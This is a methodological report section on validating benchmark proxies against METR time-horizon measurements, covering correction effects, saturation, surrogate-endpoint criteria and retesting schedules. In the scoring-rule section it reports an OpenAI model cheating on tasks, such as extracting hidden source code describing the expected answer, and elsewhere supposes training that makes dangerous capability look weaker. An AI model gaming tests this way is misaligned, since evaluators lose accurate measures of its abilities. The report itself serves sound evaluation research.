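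METR published its results on 20 February, the day the forecaster added the new fit. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) recorded 870 minutes (14.5 hours) for Opus and 390 minutes (6.5 hours) for Codex. The first fit had correctly placed Opus above Codex, but adding one more model reversed the order.

Two weeks later METR changed the target scores. Its software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and overstated the horizons of strong models. METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It also shows how much the figure for Opus depends on other choices:

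| Version of the calculation | Opus 4.6's time horizon |
|---|---|
| First published | 14 h 30 min |
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected, counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in human task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human task times | 5 h 20 min |

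In the third row, giving the model extra successes surprisingly lowers its horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a much longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper. The adjustment for human task times uses simulation-extrapolation, and METR considers its size very uncertain.

The guess of 8.7 hours for Opus was 27% below the corrected figure but 21% above the figure for private tasks. If a forecast doesn't specify which version of the target it predicts, whether it is too low or too high can depend on which version it is compared with.

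METR's 95% intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which for Opus would mean roughly 6 to 24 hours, and the guess for Opus falls well inside that range. If the correction to Codex's horizon was at most 20%, the corrected horizon must be between about 5.2 and 6.5 hours. The guess of 8.25 hours was therefore 27% to 59% too high, which is also within a factor of two.

The gap between the two models is a better test, because both attempted the same tasks and some of the luck in METR's choice of tasks cancels out. The forecaster expected Opus to lead by about 5%, but after the correction it led by 80% to 130%. Much of that lead comes from a handful of public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus did exceptionally well. Without the public tasks, the lead would be only 10% to 40% if Codex's horizon stayed about the same. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on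 those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. The forecast underestimated Opus's lead, but by how much depends on very few tasks.

### Forecasts beyond the target's range

Anthropic later began to publish a chart of its own version of the index, which includes results from internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, read the values off the chart and fitted a line to METR's horizons:

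| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

The R-squared for the 50% horizon was above 0.99, which is suspiciously high for such a noisy target. If the models' true horizons were spread evenly over a 32-fold range, and each measured horizon had an independent error with the usual factor-of-two interval, even a perfect index would have an expected R-squared of only about 0.89. But much of METR's error comes from its choice of tasks, which can shift every model's horizon in the same direction without scattering the points around the line. The close fit could also be partly luck if there were few models.

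METR couldn't check the 50% forecasts. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, and added a notice to its tracking page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A true value of 17, 40 or 200 hours would fit that result. The consultant had warned of this and suggested comparing the 80% forecasts with METR's results instead, because those forecasts fall within the range of METR's tasks.

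METR (2026) said that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current set take eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those 31, and the others have estimated times. An evaluator planning a test should check that the target can measure the scores that the proxy predicts, because a target that has reached its limit can't reveal an overestimate.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

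GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR (2026) found that this OpenAI model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
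| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

If the evaluator waits until after the runs to choose a rule for scoring cheating, someone who predicted 12 hours and someone who predicted 70 could both claim success. Choosing the rule before the runs prevents this, but it doesn't settle which rule is right, since a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly.

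METR then concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly because of the long-term trend. This is a sensible way to interpret a doubtful measurement, but a result interpreted using benchmark scores can't then serve as an independent test of a proxy made from such scores.

### Whether the target stands for real outcomes

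A proxy can pass every test against its target and still mislead if the target is a poor guide to what people want to know. METR's horizon is an indirect measure. Its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by software, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged their work as a whole. The human times come from contractors new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows it well. In a note on the metric's limits, one of the original paper's main authors adds that many readers overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

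For most benchmarks, there is little evidence linking scores to the capability they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark measures what its developers claim, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

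A *predictive validity* study checks whether scores on one test predict performance on something else that matters. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models four well-known tests of common sense and eight tasks that should require it, such as understanding indirect requests. They fitted a regression on five of the six model families and used it to predict the sixth family's scores, then repeated this for each family.

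Adding the common-sense scores to model size and general test scores clearly improved predictions on two tasks. R-squared rose from −0.28 to 0.48 for tracking people's false beliefs, and from 0.04 to 0.45 for judging whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. Gains on other tasks were smaller or depended on the scoring method, and two tasks remained unpredictable. Typically, about one of the three best models on a common-sense test was also among the three best on a task.

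Some of the weak results may be due to noise. The smallest task had only 31 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. Gevers and Daelemans also scored every task as multiple choice, so their outcomes don't closely reflect real use. Their most useful finding for an evaluator is that rewriting or filtering benchmark questions to remove flaws didn't generally improve predictions. For example, the original WinoGrande correlated with the false-belief task at 0.88, but a paraphrased version correlated at only 0.35.

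### A trial with real laboratory work

Biology provides a rarer comparison, between benchmark scores and what people achieve with a model's help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in 2025, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their specialities. Someone using that benchmark as a proxy might expect such a model to greatly help a beginner in a laboratory.

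A randomised trial published in 2026 tested this with 153 novices. One group could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together represent a complex virology procedure. About 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core procedure, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

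The trial had only about nine completions in total, too few to detect a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 points worse to 6 points better, so a near doubling of the success rate remains possible. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

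The trial is good evidence that a model can beat experts on written questions without enabling novices to succeed at a long practical procedure. Written tests don't measure skills such as using a pipette correctly or noticing a contaminated dish. But the trial only compared having a model with not having one, so it can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores help more. It also can't rule out a larger effect from 2026 models, for which no comparable trial has reported results.

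### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Trials that measure deaths or heart attacks can take years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure, that changes sooner. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for replacing the real outcome with a surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the two must be related. The most demanding criterion is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome.

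Improving a proxy can worsen the outcome it predicts, as happened with two heart-rhythm drugs. People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress irregular heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave the drugs or a placebo to patients whose irregular heartbeats had already responded to treatment. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

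Thomas Fleming and David DeMets discussed this trial and others in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996). They described several ways for a surrogate to fail, and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation if we think of a change in training as the treatment:

- The surrogate may not cause the outcome at all. PACE predicts scores on a text-only software benchmark mostly from questions about images. A developer who improved only a model's vision would raise the prediction without making the agent better at software.
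- The treatment may affect only one of several causes. Training on short programming exercises could improve a proxy made of short tasks and do nothing for planning over several hours.
- The treatment may work through a route that the surrogate misses. A better memory system could help an agent finish long tasks without changing its answers to single questions.
- The treatment may have side effects. If training made a model more capable and also more likely to cheat, its benchmark scores could rise while its METR horizon fell, because METR counts cheating as failure.

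An evaluator can test Prentice's last criterion by adding a term for the training method to the formula:

target score = a + b × proxy score + c × (1 for the new method, 0 for the old)

If the proxy captures the whole effect of the new method, c is zero. With six models of each kind, four runs of B and three of the target, the estimate of c would have a standard error of at least 2.5 points. An estimate near zero would therefore be only weak support for the proxy, because the real difference could still be 5 points. A large estimate would be a good reason to stop using the proxy for the new models.

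Medical researchers also compare many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. The AI equivalent would use many pairs of models, with one training change between the two models in each pair. That would be expensive, since a measured improvement had a reliability of only 0.08 in the earlier example.

Few AI proxies would meet Prentice's criteria, but a proxy can still rank existing models if those models resemble the ones used to calibrate it. The criteria matter when a developer uses the proxy to choose between training methods, or when an evaluator applies it to models trained in a new way.

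### How a tested proxy fails later

Developers may train on the proxy or on very similar tasks. Suppose practice on similar tasks raises a model's B score by 10 points but leaves its true target score unchanged. The line for a four-run average of B has a slope of 0.68, so the predicted target score rises by 6.8 points. Repeating B won't reveal the error, because the model really is better at B. Epoch AI acknowledges that this kind of optimisation can inflate its index, and sees some evidence that developers of openly released models do it more. Conversely, training a model to avoid a proxy's questions could make a dangerous capability look weaker than it is.

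Either test can also become so easy that it no longer separates the best models. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already called its expanded task set nearly saturated.

A change in the software around the model can also break the link between a proxy and the direct measurement. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven systems through both the programming interface that evaluators normally use and the public chatbot website. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the programming interface, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Changing the instructions and settings didn't reliably remove it. Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that both routes led to exactly the same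 model, and neither can anyone else who wants to predict a product's behaviour from such tests.

Proxy failures are hardest to foresee when a new kind of model appears. Ho and colleagues projected the trend in their index forward from September 2024, just before models that reason at length before answering became common. Their forecast for the following year was slightly too low, and every model that set a new record in that period was a reasoning model. Differences between developers cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. If the calibration models come mostly from one developer, the fitted line will reflect that developer's strengths and weaknesses.

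### Warning signs and when to retest

Some problems show up before the evaluator pays for any direct runs:

| Warning sign | Possible cause | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| A model does much better on the published proxy tasks than on new ones | Training on the proxy | Write or generate fresh tasks of the same difficulty |
| A model scores outside the range of the calibration models, or near 100% | Extrapolation or saturation | Add harder tasks and widen the interval |
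| Two proxies that used to agree now give different predictions | A new kind of model, or training on one of them | Compare the individual task results |
| Adding or removing one model changes the predictions a lot | Too few models or benchmarks | Refit without each model in turn |
| Unusually high scores or very short runs | Cheating or a broken grader | Read the logs |

Even if a new model passes these checks and looks ordinary on the proxy, it can still be unusual on the target, so evaluators should run the target directly on the first model from a new developer, the first trained with a new method, and the first tested after any change to the scaffold or grader. Decisions about a danger threshold also need direct runs unless the prediction is very far from the threshold.

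For other new models, directly measuring a random one in four, with three runs each, is enough. At PaperBench's price, this costs about $7,100 per new model on average, compared with $28,500 for measuring every model three times.

The evaluator keeps a record of the last eight misses. In the invented example, the evaluator would have reason to stop relying on B if those misses averaged more than 4 points in either direction, or if two of the eight results fell outside their 95% intervals. A sound proxy will sometimes fail this test by chance, particularly if the evaluator applies it after every new result. A false alarm leads to a few extra direct runs, which usually does much less harm than trusting a broken proxy for another year.

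Retesting on a fixed schedule is also useful, because models can leave the calibrated range quickly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models are improving fast enough to double the METR horizon every four to five months. A calibration line that covered the best models a year ago would now have to extrapolate to horizons five to eight times longer. At that rate, retesting at least twice a year is reasonable even when nothing looks wrong.

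If the proxy fails, the evaluator can refit it using all the models measured so far, including those on which it failed. Those models then become calibration models and can't be used to test the refitted proxy, so the evaluator has to publish new predictions and wait for new models.
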